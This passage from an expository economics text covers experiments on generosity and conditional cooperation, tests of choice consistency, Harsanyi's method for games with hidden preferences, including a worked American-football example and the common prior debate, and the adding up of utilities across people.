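Here a is the weight on the student's own points. The closer ρ is to 1, the more willing the student is to lower one person's points to raise the other's by more, and a very negative ρ means the student insists on equality. The estimates of a ran from 0.58 for the group closest to wanting the largest total to 0.76 for the nearly selfish group. ρ was above 0.6 for both of these groups and −0.35 for the group closest to wanting equality. Each function describes a whole group, so the estimates don't show any differences within it.

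When a token was worth the same to both people, students gave away 23% on average. Few of the students whose choices exactly fitted a utility function gave close to that amount, since the selfish ones gave nothing and those who wanted equality gave half.

If the payoffs in Adam and Eve's Prisoner's Dilemma are in pounds, a selfish Adam plays Hawk and an Adam who wants the largest total plays Dove, whatever Eve does. An Adam who wants equality in the table's sense plays whatever he expects Eve to play, because he prefers £3 each to £4 for him and £1 for her, and £2 each to £1 for him and £4 for her.

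### Giving if others give

Tony's attitude to the Christmas fair was like this last one. He gave nothing because he expected nothing from his neighbours, while Vincent would have given nothing in any case. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to tell such people apart without knowing what they expect. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common fund, which paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. So a student who contributed a token lost 0.6 tokens, and the other three gained 1.2 between them.

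Each student made an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table stating what they would contribute for each whole-number average the others might give, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group, whose contribution was set to their table entry for the average of the others' ordinary contributions. Because the table covered every case, students had no reason to base their answers on what they expected the others to give. They played only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

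Half of the students (22) gave more when others gave more, and four of these matched the others exactly. Another 13 gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens and then less as it rose further. The last three followed other patterns.

Most people who gave more when others gave more still gave slightly less than the others did. This could explain why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave last time, contributions of 10 tokens fall to 8, then 6.4, then 5.1, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to this wish to give slightly less than others. Binmore took it as a sign that people learn to maximize their own earnings. The Zurich students' answers hardly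 changed when they filled in the table again after the experiment, but they had played only one game and so had little to learn from.

The table removes the effect of expectations but not of misunderstandings, and misunderstandings may be why some people match even computers. All 44 students had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, so serious confusion is less likely here.

The sample was small, but the main result has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. The most common type was conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Many people gave nothing, and hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave. The proportions can vary from place to place. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a Russian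 study with a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

### Ultimatum games outside universities

In the ultimatum game, university students most often offer half of the money, offer 40% to 45% on average, and reject offers of 20% about half the time. But students may be more alike than people in general, so Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. Three of the groups were foragers, six practised slash-and-burn farming, four were nomadic herders and two were small-scale settled farmers.

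People in none of the 15 societies behaved as if everyone cared only about their own money and expected the same of others. But the societies differed from each other much more than student populations do. People tended to play the games more generously and cooperatively in societies that were more involved in markets and where everyday life rewarded cooperation more. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how people played.

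This and the finding that most of the variation in the Global Preference Survey lies within countries can both be true. Members of a society may differ a great deal in generosity even if one can't predict which of them will be generous. Henrich and colleagues also looked for groups with very different ways of life, whereas a representative sample of a whole country would mostly average such groups together.

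A generous offer in the ultimatum game may also come from fear that the other player will reject a low one. In the dictator game, where nobody can reject anything, students' average gifts are usually between 20% and 30%, and the most common gift is nothing. So much of what students offer in the ultimatum game may reflect how they expect the responder to react. Different expectations could also explain some of the variation between the 15 societies. Henrich and colleagues found that people often played the way they dealt with each other in everyday life, so they probably brought their everyday expectations to the game too.

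### Does each person have a stable utility function?

To compare people's preferences, we have to assume that each person's are reasonably stable. Economists test this by checking whether any utility function fits all of a person's choices. The buyer of bread and coffee failed the test in just two trips, buying one bundle on the first and another on the second, each time when the other bundle would have cost less. A utility function that fit both choices would have to rank each bundle above the other, which is impossible.

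The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this to longer chains of choices. If someone's choices imply, directly or through a chain, that they like A at least as much as B, they must never buy B when A costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when they fit some continuous utility function in which more of each good is better. Selfish and generous people can both satisfy GARP, because any such function is allowed.

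Afriat also proposed a score for how close a person comes to passing. On the second trip, the buyer spent 67 when the other bundle would have cost 65, or 97% as much. If we ignore savings of 3% or less, the contradiction disappears, so the buyer's score is 0.97. Someone who never violates GARP scores 1.

On this test, only 18 of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students violated any of the consistency conditions, and only three scored below 0.95. Luck can't explain this, since 78% of simulated people who chose at random violated the conditions over 8 choices, and 95% did over 11.

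In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010) found lower consistency in a broader group. Members of a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households divided money between risky assets at many different prices. Their average score was 0.881, and 45% scored above 0.95. Scores were higher among people with more income and education, and lower among older people. Choi and colleagues regard the score as a measure of how well people decide. They argue that differences in wants, beliefs and circumstances have little influence on it, because people can score well whatever their tastes and the experimenters set the prices. Among households with similar incomes, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more wealth.

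*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation close to zero between how consistently people chose in an experiment and how consistently they shopped, which is evidence against consistency being a general skill. The study used records of how much meat and vegetables 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China bought over 24 months, and at what prices. The same customers also divided tokens between two accounts 22 times, knowing that a random draw would decide which account paid out. Average consistency scores were nevertheless almost the same in the supermarket (0.946) and the experiment (0.941).

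Noise alone probably can't explain this. In a similar group of customers, supermarket scores from two different two-year periods had a correlation of about 0.15. When 302 other customers divided money between accounts, between themselves and a partner, and between ham and tomatoes, the correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. If a single skill explained all these correlations, we would expect a correlation of roughly √(0.15 × 0.32) ≈ 0.2 between supermarket and experiment scores, which would be easy to detect with 1,055 people.

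Chen and colleagues also compared each person's choices with random ones. They kept the prices but shuffled how the person had divided their money on different occasions, and checked how often the shuffled choices scored higher than the real ones. The shuffled choices scored higher less than 5% of the time for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Shoppers are probably less random than the supermarket figure suggests. Someone with the utility function u = xy always spends half their budget on bread. If that share varies slightly from month to month, shuffling the months makes little difference, so this very steady shopper may count as random.

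Tastes can also change with the season. Chen and colleagues scored the spring and autumn purchases separately and then together. Combining them lowered the score by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.009 when they split the same purchases at random instead of by season. Customers shifted towards vegetables in spring. Some of the apparent inconsistency is therefore a real change in what people want, but the seasons account for very little of it.

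People's choices in experiments may be more consistent than their preferences. Picking the middle option, for example, is an easy rule that can produce consistent choices even if the person has no settled views about risk or fairness. When the two prices were similar, just over a quarter of the 302 customers kept choosing options near the middle in the task with risky accounts. Of these, 45% did the same when sharing with a partner, compared with 20% of the others.

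Many people's choices within one task therefore come close to fitting a utility function, but there is little evidence that a single function describes a person across tasks. To predict how someone will divide money with a partner, a modeller should fit the function to that person's choices about sharing rather than their grocery purchases.

### Claims that hold for nearly everyone

The premise that people like more money for themselves usually holds. Andreoni and Miller had 34 students set the value of tokens that they and a partner held, from 0 to 10 cents each. In one choice, the student held 10 tokens and the partner held 130, so at 10 cents the student would get $1 and the partner $13. A student who chose a lower value gave up their own money to reduce the partner's. Across five such choices, students chose the full 10 cents 88% of the time, but eight of the 34 went lower at least once,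 mostly when the partner stood to get more than they did.

People also tend to give more when what they give up is worth more to the recipient. Students with 40 tokens to divide gave away an average of 12.8 when each token was worth three times as much to their partner as to them, and 8 when it was worth a third as much. These averages, too, include people who never give anything, whatever the tokens are worth to their partner.

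Claims about the kinds of people one will meet hold up better than claims about what everyone is like. Studies in different countries have repeatedly found people who give only if others do and people who never give, but the Russian replication suggests that one can't assume the full mix is the same everywhere. Stigler and Becker could still say that all these people share the same deeper tastes, since none of these studies measured tastes at that level. Someone organising a collection for a village hall can reasonably expect to meet both kinds, but would have to find out locally how many there are of each and how much they would give.

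## Games between players who want different things

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve each knew both sets of payoffs. If players want different things and everyone knows what each wants, a modeller only has to write different numbers in the table. Hidden wants are harder to model. Someone collecting money for a village hall may know what kinds of neighbour to expect but not which neighbour is which, and the neighbours may not know this about each other either. Game theorists usually model hidden wants with a method that John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968.

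### Types and nature's lottery

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, began by explaining that the study of such games had made so little progress because each player's choice depends on an endless series of beliefs about other players' beliefs. Whether Tony gives to the Christmas fair, for example, depends on what he thinks Vincent wants, what he thinks Vincent thinks Tony wants, and so on. In a group of five neighbours, the first two steps alone would require each neighbour to have opinions about what four people want and about the sixteen opinions those four hold.

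Harsanyi replaced this regress with a lottery:

1. The modeller lists the types that each player could be. A type covers whatever matters about a player that the others don't know, such as their tastes, their resources and their beliefs.
2. Before play begins, "nature" draws a type for every player. All the players know the probability of each combination of types.
3. Each player learns their own type and nobody else's. They then work out how likely the other players' types are, given their own.
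4. A strategy specifies what the player would do as each type they could have been.

Tony's strategy covers even wants he doesn't have, because Vincent doesn't know which Tony he is facing, so Vincent's best choice depends on what every possible Tony would do.

The players are now in much the same position as people in a card game, who know the rules and the pack but can't see each other's hands. Theorists already had methods for such games. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that an ordinary equilibrium of the lottery game gives what he called a Bayesian equilibrium of the original one. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of any player could do better by acting differently. In symbols, the action that player i's strategy gives to type tᵢ must maximize

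Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t)

over the available actions a. Here t₋ᵢ stands for the other players' types, t for everyone's types together, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ) for what the others do as those types, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for how likely type tᵢ thinks those types are. The sum runs over all the combinations of types the others could be.

The same method works when players don't know whether an opponent has some option. The modeller can include a type for whom that option has a payoff so low that they would never choose it. Harsanyi also considered games played for money, where everyone may know that a player prefers more to less but not how much risk they would take to get it. The other players then know the order of that player's payoffs but not their relative sizes.

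### The Football Game

Besides objecting that real players dislike risk, Gordon Tullock asked what happens when a player dislikes one of their own options. Rasmusen answered him by turning a bare table of Tullock's into a story about American football. The team with the ball can throw it forward (a pass) or carry it (a run), and the defenders prepare for one or the other. The numbers are yards gained, with the attackers' payoff first:

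| | Defenders guard against the run | Defenders guard against the pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| **Run** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Let θ be the probability of a pass and γ the probability that the defenders guard against the run. As with Row and Column, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so each side has to leave the other indifferent:

- The attackers are indifferent when 5γ − 5(1 − γ) = −γ + (1 − γ), so γ = 1/2.
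- The defenders are indifferent when −5θ + (1 − θ) = 5θ − (1 − θ), so θ = 1/6.

To deal with Tullock's objections, Rasmusen supposes that the attackers are ahead and would mind losing ground more than they would enjoy gaining it. Their captain is also jealous of the attention that the crowd gives to his receivers, so he loses c whenever he calls a pass. The new payoffs are informed guesses:

| | Defenders guard against the run | Defenders guard against the pass |
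|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 3 − c, −3 | −8 − c, 8 |
| **Run** | −3, 3 | 1, −1 |

- The attackers are indifferent when (3 − c)γ − (8 + c)(1 − γ) = −3γ + (1 − γ). This simplifies to 15γ = 9 + c, so γ = 3/5 + c/15.
- The defenders are indifferent when −3θ + 3(1 − θ) = 8θ − (1 − θ), so θ = 4/15.

Although the attackers have become more cautious, they now pass 27% of the time instead of 17%. As with Row, their probabilities depend only on their opponents' payoffs. Preparing for the wrong play now lowers the defenders' payoff by 4 instead of 2 when the attackers run, and by 11 instead of 10 when they pass. The defenders therefore have more reason to guard against the run, so the attackers must pass more often to keep them indifferent between the two defenses.

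The captain's jealousy changes how the defenders play but not how he does. If c rises from 0 to 1 and everyone knows it, he passes just as often, while the defenders guard against the run 67% of the time instead of 60%. If he passed any less, they would always guard against the run, and passing would become worthwhile again. So an observer could not detect his jealousy from his own play. This holds only while c is below 6. Above that, he would rather run even when he is certain that the defenders expect it.

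### When the captain's taste is private

Now suppose that c is either 0 or 1 and only the attacking captain knows which. The defending captain thinks the two values are equally likely, and the attacking captain knows this. The formula for γ implies that the attacking captain is indifferent at γ = 3/5 if c = 0 and at γ = 2/3 if c = 1.

- If γ were below 3/5, neither type would pass. The defenders would then always guard against the run, which would make γ equal to 1.
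- If γ were above 3/5, the captain with c = 0 would always pass, so the chance of a pass would be at least a half. That is more than 4/15, so the defenders would always guard against the pass, which would make γ equal to 0.

Only γ = 3/5 is left. The jealous captain then gets −1.4 from running and −2.4 from passing, so he never passes. The defenders are indifferent only if the overall chance of a pass is 4/15, so the other type's passing probability θ₀ must satisfy

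½θ₀ + ½ × 0 = 4/15, which gives θ₀ = 8/15.

(Rasmusen later writes that the jealous type passes with probability 1, but his own calculation gives 0.)

Secrecy helps the jealous captain. If the defenders knew he was jealous, they would guard against the run two-thirds of the time, and his expected payoff would be −1.67 instead of −1.4. The captain with c = 0 gets −1.4 whether or not the defenders know his type.

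### Settled choices that look random

Rasmusen argues that in equilibria where players choose at random, a choice only has to look random to the opponents. Such equilibria can therefore apply even though few captains throw dice in the huddle. A captain might base the choice on the time left on the clock, or make it before the game. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, likewise treats random strategies as an expression of the other players' uncertainty rather than as deliberate randomizing.

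Harsanyi suggested in 1973 that small hidden differences in taste could make players appear to randomize. Suppose c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2. Captains with c below some cut-off always pass, and those above it always run. For the chance of a pass to be 4/15, the cut-off has to be 4/15 of the way from 0 to 2, at about 0.53. Only a captain exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, but a defender who can't see c faces a 27% chance of a pass, just as if the captain were randomizing.

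The differences can be tiny. If c lies between 0.98 and 1.02, the cut-off is about 0.991, and the defenders guard against the run 66.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as when everyone knows that c is 1. Explaining the defenders' apparent randomness in the same way would require giving them hidden tastes too.

If captains pass 27% of the time, each may be mixing his plays, or some may always pass and others always run. Looking at several choices by the same captain would help distinguish these cases, although his choices may also vary because his jealousy changes from week to week.

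### A small doubt about wants

Not knowing what another player wants can also change whether people cooperate. If Adam and Eve play their Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, reasoning back from the last round implies that both should play Hawk every time. Rasmusen describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and three colleagues, who added a small chance that one player follows "tit for tat", starting with Dove and then copying the other player's last move regardless of the payoff.

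If Adam might be such a player, Eve has a reason to play Dove, because he might stop cooperating in later rounds if she plays Hawk. A selfish Adam also has a reason to play Dove, since playing Hawk would reveal that he is selfish. In a long enough game, both can cooperate until close to the end, even if Adam is selfish.

The result depends on which unusual type the modeller adds. If the unusual Adam always played Hawk instead of copying, Eve would gain nothing by cooperating, and both would play Hawk throughout, as before. A very rare type can therefore change the prediction completely, and it is hard to find out from surveys or experiments whether players suspect that one exists.

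### What the modeller has to assume instead

Harsanyi's method doesn't require players to know what the others want, but it does require a list of the things they might want and an assumption about how likely everyone thinks each of them is. In the Football Game, changing the defending captain's belief gives these results:

| Defender's probability that c = 0 | Captain with c = 0 passes | Captain with c = 1 passes | Defenders guard against the run |
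|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/15 | – | 3/5 |
| 1/2 | 8/15 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 1/5 | 1 | 1/12 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 4/15 | 2/3 |

The chance that a captain with c = 0 passes ranges from 27% to 100% depending on the defender's belief, so we need to know that belief to predict what he will do. The overall chance of a pass, weighted by the defender's belief, is 4/15 in every row. So if that belief matches the actual mix of captains, an analyst who knows only how often captains pass can't work out what the defender believes.

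The attacking captain also has to know the defender's belief. Rasmusen notes that a modeller can allow for uncertainty about that belief, though this makes the game more complicated. But then a player must have beliefs about those beliefs, and the regress starts again unless the modeller makes an assumption that stops it.

### Beliefs that fit together

Harsanyi's lottery implies that everyone's beliefs come from a single set of probabilities, which each player updates on learning their own type. Economists call this the common prior assumption. It doesn't restrict the captains' beliefs in the Football Game, because only one captain has a hidden taste, and a result in *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) implies that beliefs always fit a common prior in such cases.

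The assumption of a common prior becomes demanding when both players have private information. Suppose the defender thinks there is either a 40% or a 50% chance that the attacker is jealous, depending on which gossip the defender has heard. The attacker knows whether he himself is jealous, and either way he thinks the defender is equally likely to hold each opinion. No common prior fits these beliefs, because if the attacker is right, the gossip has nothing to do with whether he is jealous and shouldn't change the defender's opinion.

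Four probabilities describe these beliefs, one for each type of each captain, and they fit a common prior only if two ratios are equal. The attacker's odds on which opinion the defender holds are the same for both of the attacker's types, so their ratio is 1. The defender's odds on jealousy are 2 to 3 for one type and even for the other, so their ratio is 2/3. The ratios differ, so these beliefs have no common prior. Hellman and Samet prove that when both players have several types, the beliefs that fit a common prior form a "small" set, meaning that an arbitrarily slight change in someone's beliefs can break the fit. This makes the assumption of a common prior restrictive but not necessarily unrealistic. People don't pick their beliefs at random, and those who have learned from similar experience may well have beliefs that nearly fit together.

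### Why should beliefs be shared if tastes are not?

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utility functions but were unwilling to use personal probabilities. Savage's theorem, after all, derives both from one person's choices. Part of the answer is that beliefs can be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. A scout could advise a captain on how likely the defenders are to expect a pass, but no expert could advise him on whether to enjoy passing.

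Aumann's justification is that people's probabilities differ because their information differs. That is plausible for two scouts who have watched different matches. But Aumann allows "information" to include upbringing and even genetic makeup, which makes it hard to think of any difference in belief that could not be explained by different information. Harsanyi's claim that people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences has a similar weakness.

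The broad reading also requires us to imagine what a person would have believed before having any upbringing or genes. Harsanyi himself called it unrealistic to suppose that players exist for a time without knowing their own type. Dekel and Gul argue in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that good reasons for assuming players understand the same model do not justify assuming they ever had a prior belief about which of its states they were in. If there was no such earlier stage, it is unclear what accepting a common prior means.

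Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, reply by restating the assumption in terms of the beliefs people have now. They start from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

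The captains don't violate this theorem, because no probability on which they differ is common knowledge. But they do disagree in a broader sense. Bonanno and Nehring show how with an example of Gul's about rain, which has the same structure. Imagine a ticket that pays these amounts in pence:

| | Defender thinks 40% | Defender thinks 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker is jealous** | 0 | 22 |
| **Attacker is not jealous** | 20 | 2 |

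The attacker expects the ticket to pay 11p on average, whether or not he is jealous. The defender expects 0.6 × 20 = 12p if he holds the first opinion and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12p if he holds the second. Both captains can work this out, so they knowingly disagree about the value of the ticket. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two people, a weak form of the common prior assumption holds exactly when there is no disagreement of this kind. This gives the assumption a clear meaning without an imaginary earlier stage, but extending the result to larger groups requires a further condition whose meaning they find less clear.

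The ticket also suggests an argument for the assumption. An outsider could buy it from the attacker for 11.3p, sell it to the defender for 11.7p, and profit whatever happened. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* uses the gambles that players would accept to reconcile common priors with personal probabilities. The argument is strongest for players who can bet with each other or with outsiders, so it is weaker for neighbours deciding what to give to a fair, who rarely bet.

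### Does the evidence allow it?

Financial markets offer a rough test of the assumption that people share a common prior. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, begins from earlier proofs that new information will not by itself lead people with the same priors to trade. If someone offers to sell me a share because of what they have just learned, the offer is a reason to doubt that the share is worth the price. Yet people trade heavily on stock exchanges. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* presents this as a problem for the theory but lists several explanations besides different priors, including mistakes, limited reasoning and a lack of common knowledge. People also trade because they want different things, as when a pensioner sells shares to pay for a holiday. Heavy trading is therefore a reason to doubt the theory's assumptions as a whole,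 but not the common prior in particular.

Even if people share a prior, they may not know it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument supports only the claim that rational people start from the same probabilities, not the claim that each knows what the others started from. Harsanyi's method needs that knowledge too, because without it Vincent can't work out what Tony believes.

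The practical defence of assuming a common prior is that different priors would give a modeller enough freedom to generate "virtually any outcome", as the economist Larry Samuelson puts it in a passage Hellman quotes. This is a good reason to want some restriction on beliefs, but not a reason to think that players do share a prior. Game theorists already let payoffs vary freely and then look for evidence about them, and they could ask players what they expect as well as what they want.

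Harsanyi thought the method could work without common priors. He credits the economist Reinhard Selten with a version of the lottery in which every type is a separate player, which works even when the players' beliefs are inconsistent. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by \`Bayesian' Players, Part III*, recommended assuming consistent beliefs unless there are special reasons not to, and extended the theory to cases where there are. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* goes further by questioning the search for "solution concepts" and starting from each player's personal probabilities. On this approach, a defender who thinks there is a 30% chance of a pass should guard against it, because 30% is more than 4/15. This is sound advice for the defender, but a modeller can't use it to predict his 30% estimate.

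### Rules that work whatever people believe

The designer of a game can sometimes choose rules that make the players' beliefs irrelevant. Suppose Rosa sells her piano by sealed bids, and it is worth £500 to Nadia. If the winner pays their own bid, Nadia's best bid depends on what she thinks others will offer. Suppose she has one rival, whose bid she thinks is equally likely to be any amount up to £400. Her best bid is then £250. If she thinks the limit is £200, her best bid is £200.

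In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Nadia should now bid £500 whatever she believes about the other bidders. If the best rival bid is below £500, she wins and pays less than the piano is worth to her, and changing her bid can't lower the price. If it is above £500, she could win only by paying more than the piano is worth to her. Nobody needs a list of types or a common prior, and the piano goes to whoever values it most.

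Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank three or more options in any order, and any of the options could win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets one person decide the result or sometimes rewards voting dishonestly.

The auction also works only if bidders care about nothing but the piano and their own money. Some students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave up money to leave their partner with less. If Nadia wanted a rival to have less, she might bid above £500 to make him pay more, and how much she bid would depend on what she expected him to bid.

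## Using one utility function for many people

A game theorist gives each player a separate utility function. But a council choosing between two bus routes, or a central bank forecasting what households will buy, would find a single function for everybody easier to use. They could add up people's utilities, invent one person who stands in for the group, or estimate one function from everyone's choices together. Each method requires assumptions about how people compare with one another, which aren't needed for one person's utility function.

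### Adding utilities

Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and Vincent prefers Pizza Bella Napoli. Suppose they want to eat together, and their choices between gambles give them the utilities in the first row. Each cell lists the utility of Vesuvio, then that of Bella Napoli.

| | Tony | Vincent | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 4, 1 | 2, 3 | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Vincent's utilities times 4 | 4, 1 | 8, 12 | 12, 13 | 4, 1 |
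| Tony's utilities plus 5 | 9, 6 | 2, 3 | 11, 9 | 2, 3 |

Vesuvio has the larger total on the original scales, but Bella Napoli has the larger total once we multiply Vincent's utilities by 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, including his preferences between gambles, because his function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, as Baccelli and Mongin put it. Neither man's preferences determine which unit to use.

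Adding 5 to Tony's utilities raises both totals equally, so it can't change which is larger. But it matters under a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which is to do the best we can for whoever is worse off. That rule picks Vesuvio in the first row and Bella Napoli in the third. Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that adding people's utilities requires us to compare differences in utility between people, while Rawls's rule requires us to compare levels.

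An ordinalist can consistently compare levels of utility between people, but not differences. If we could match two of Tony's gains against the same gain of Vincent's, we could match Tony's two gains against each other, which ordinalism rules out. For someone who accepts cardinal utility, comparing levels is enough to compare differences. If Tony is exactly as well off at Vesuvio as Vincent is at Bella Napoli, and exactly as well off at Bella Napoli as Vincent is at Vesuvio, then the difference in utility between the two restaurants is the same size for both men, which gives us a common unit.

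### Looking for a common unit

People often compare other people's gains. Harsanyi gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Critics such as Robbins objected that we have no access to other people's minds. Harsanyi replied that we can estimate how someone's nature and experience shape what they enjoy. These estimates are often wrong, particularly about people from a very different background, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. Harsanyi conceded that if some people claim to love an obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it enormously or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few political decisions depend on such cases.

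Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses Edgeworth's unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, to defend comparing utility between people. Counting these increases equally for everyone gives a common unit. But a wine taster who can distinguish fifty levels of enjoyment would then count ten times as much as a friend who can distinguish five, and it isn't at all obvious that wine matters ten times as much to the taster.

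Another method gives each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. With only two options, everyone has a gap of 1, so adding utilities is the same as counting votes, and the two restaurants tie. If Tony and Vincent also consider Pizza Roma, which is worth 2 to Tony and −7 to Vincent on the original scales, Vincent's gap between the first two restaurants shrinks to 0.1 because his range is now ten times as wide. Tony's gap stays at 1, so Vesuvio wins by 1.9 to 1. Adding Pizza Roma breaks the tie even though both men like it less than Vesuvio.

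### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, Harsanyi proved that anyone who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group, and whose ranking meets certain conditions, must rank them by a sum of utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the conditions as follows:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory.
- The ranking on behalf of the group satisfies it too.
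- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group ranking. If someone also finds it strictly better, the group ranking puts it strictly higher. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

The group ranking then orders lotteries by the expected value of a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each u is one person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and each weight a is positive.

For example, suppose Eve is choosing for Tony and Vincent, and each man's utility is 1 for his best outcome and 0 for his worst. Eve's utility function for the pair gives 0 if both get their worst, 0.6 if only Tony gets his best, and 0.3 if only Vincent does. What utility must she assign to both getting their best?

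1. Consider two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, Tony gets his best on heads and Vincent gets his best on tails. In the second, both get their best on heads and both get their worst on tails.
2. Each man has an even chance of his best outcome either way, so each is indifferent between the gambles.
3. By the Pareto condition, Eve must be indifferent too.
4. The first gamble is worth ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45 to her. The second is worth half of what she assigns to both getting their best. So she must assign that outcome 0.9, which is 0.6 + 0.3.

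The weights of 0.6 and 0.3 came from Eve. If we multiply Vincent's utilities by 4, his weight falls to 0.075 and her ranking stays the same. So the theorem shows that Eve has already compared Tony with Vincent, but it doesn't provide a way to compare them. Greaves agrees with critics that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum, not the utilitarian view that everyone's well-being counts equally.

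Someone who cares about equality may object to step 3. Eve might reasonably prefer the second gamble because it always treats the two men alike, while the first always leaves one with his best outcome and the other with his worst. Others object to applying expected utility to a group ranking. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child, breaks the second condition.

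The Pareto condition also looks less convincing when people agree for different reasons. The two football captains valued the same ticket at 11p and 12p, so both would welcome a sale at 11.5p, but only because they disagree about the facts. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their tastes but not about the facts. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because everyone accepts the same probabilities for each lottery, but people rarely agree on the probabilities for real policies.

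Harsanyi had a second argument for adding utilities. He asked what someone would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. That person faces a lottery over lives, whose expected utility is the average of everyone's utilities. Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would choose whatever was best for the worst off.

### Is it a sum of well-being?

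The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the theorem but denied that it has any bearing on utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, while Harsanyi adds up numbers that summarize choices between gambles. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi offers "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

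Tom wants every extra pound equally but dislikes risk, so his utility for gambles is (x/100)^0.76. Suppose we have 100 pounds to divide between Tom and a twin with the same preferences. If we weight the twins equally, their utilities add up to about 1.18 for an equal split and 1 if one of them gets everything, so the equal split is better by Harsanyi's formula. But if we add up how much each twin wants his money, both divisions come to 1. For two people like Priya, who want each extra pound less than the last, the equal split is better by both sums. The two Priyas make the same choices between gambles as the twins, so we can't use the theorem to tell the two pairs apart.

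Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, sets out a related objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal. If we raise 2 to the power of each person's expected utility, the results still rank lotteries correctly, but an unweighted sum of expected utilities becomes a product of the new numbers. Harsanyi's formula is a sum only because he chose to represent each person's preferences with expected utilities.

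Harsanyi never fully answered Sen. He thought that anyone who used these utilities to choose policies but refused to call them welfare was engaged in a "camouflage operation".

One could close the gap by assuming that people's choices between gambles match their strength of preference, so that Tom cannot exist. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this too direct, since it assumes the very thing in dispute. They start instead from an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by adding up well-being, on whatever scale. They assume only that each person's well-being ranks sure outcomes as that person does, that well-being varies continuously, and that people's interests are diverse enough. Then they suppose that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. For two people with well-being z₁ and z₂, this requires

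f(z₁ + z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

The left side is the utilitarian's own utility for gambles, which must rise with total well-being. The right side is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If we raise z₁ and lower z₂ by one unit each, the left side stays the same. Then f₁ must rise by as much as f₂ falls, whatever the starting levels. This is possible only if both functions are straight lines, so well-being and utility for gambles differ at most in their unit and zero point.

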